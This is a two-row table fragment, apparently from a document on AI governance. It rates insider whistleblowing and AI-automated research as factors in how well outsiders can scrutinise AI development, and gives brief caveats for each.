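| Insiders resign and speak out | Better | Some warnings are vague, and the law protects few people |
| AI does more of the research | Unclear | It helps outsiders only if they get good models and enough computing power |
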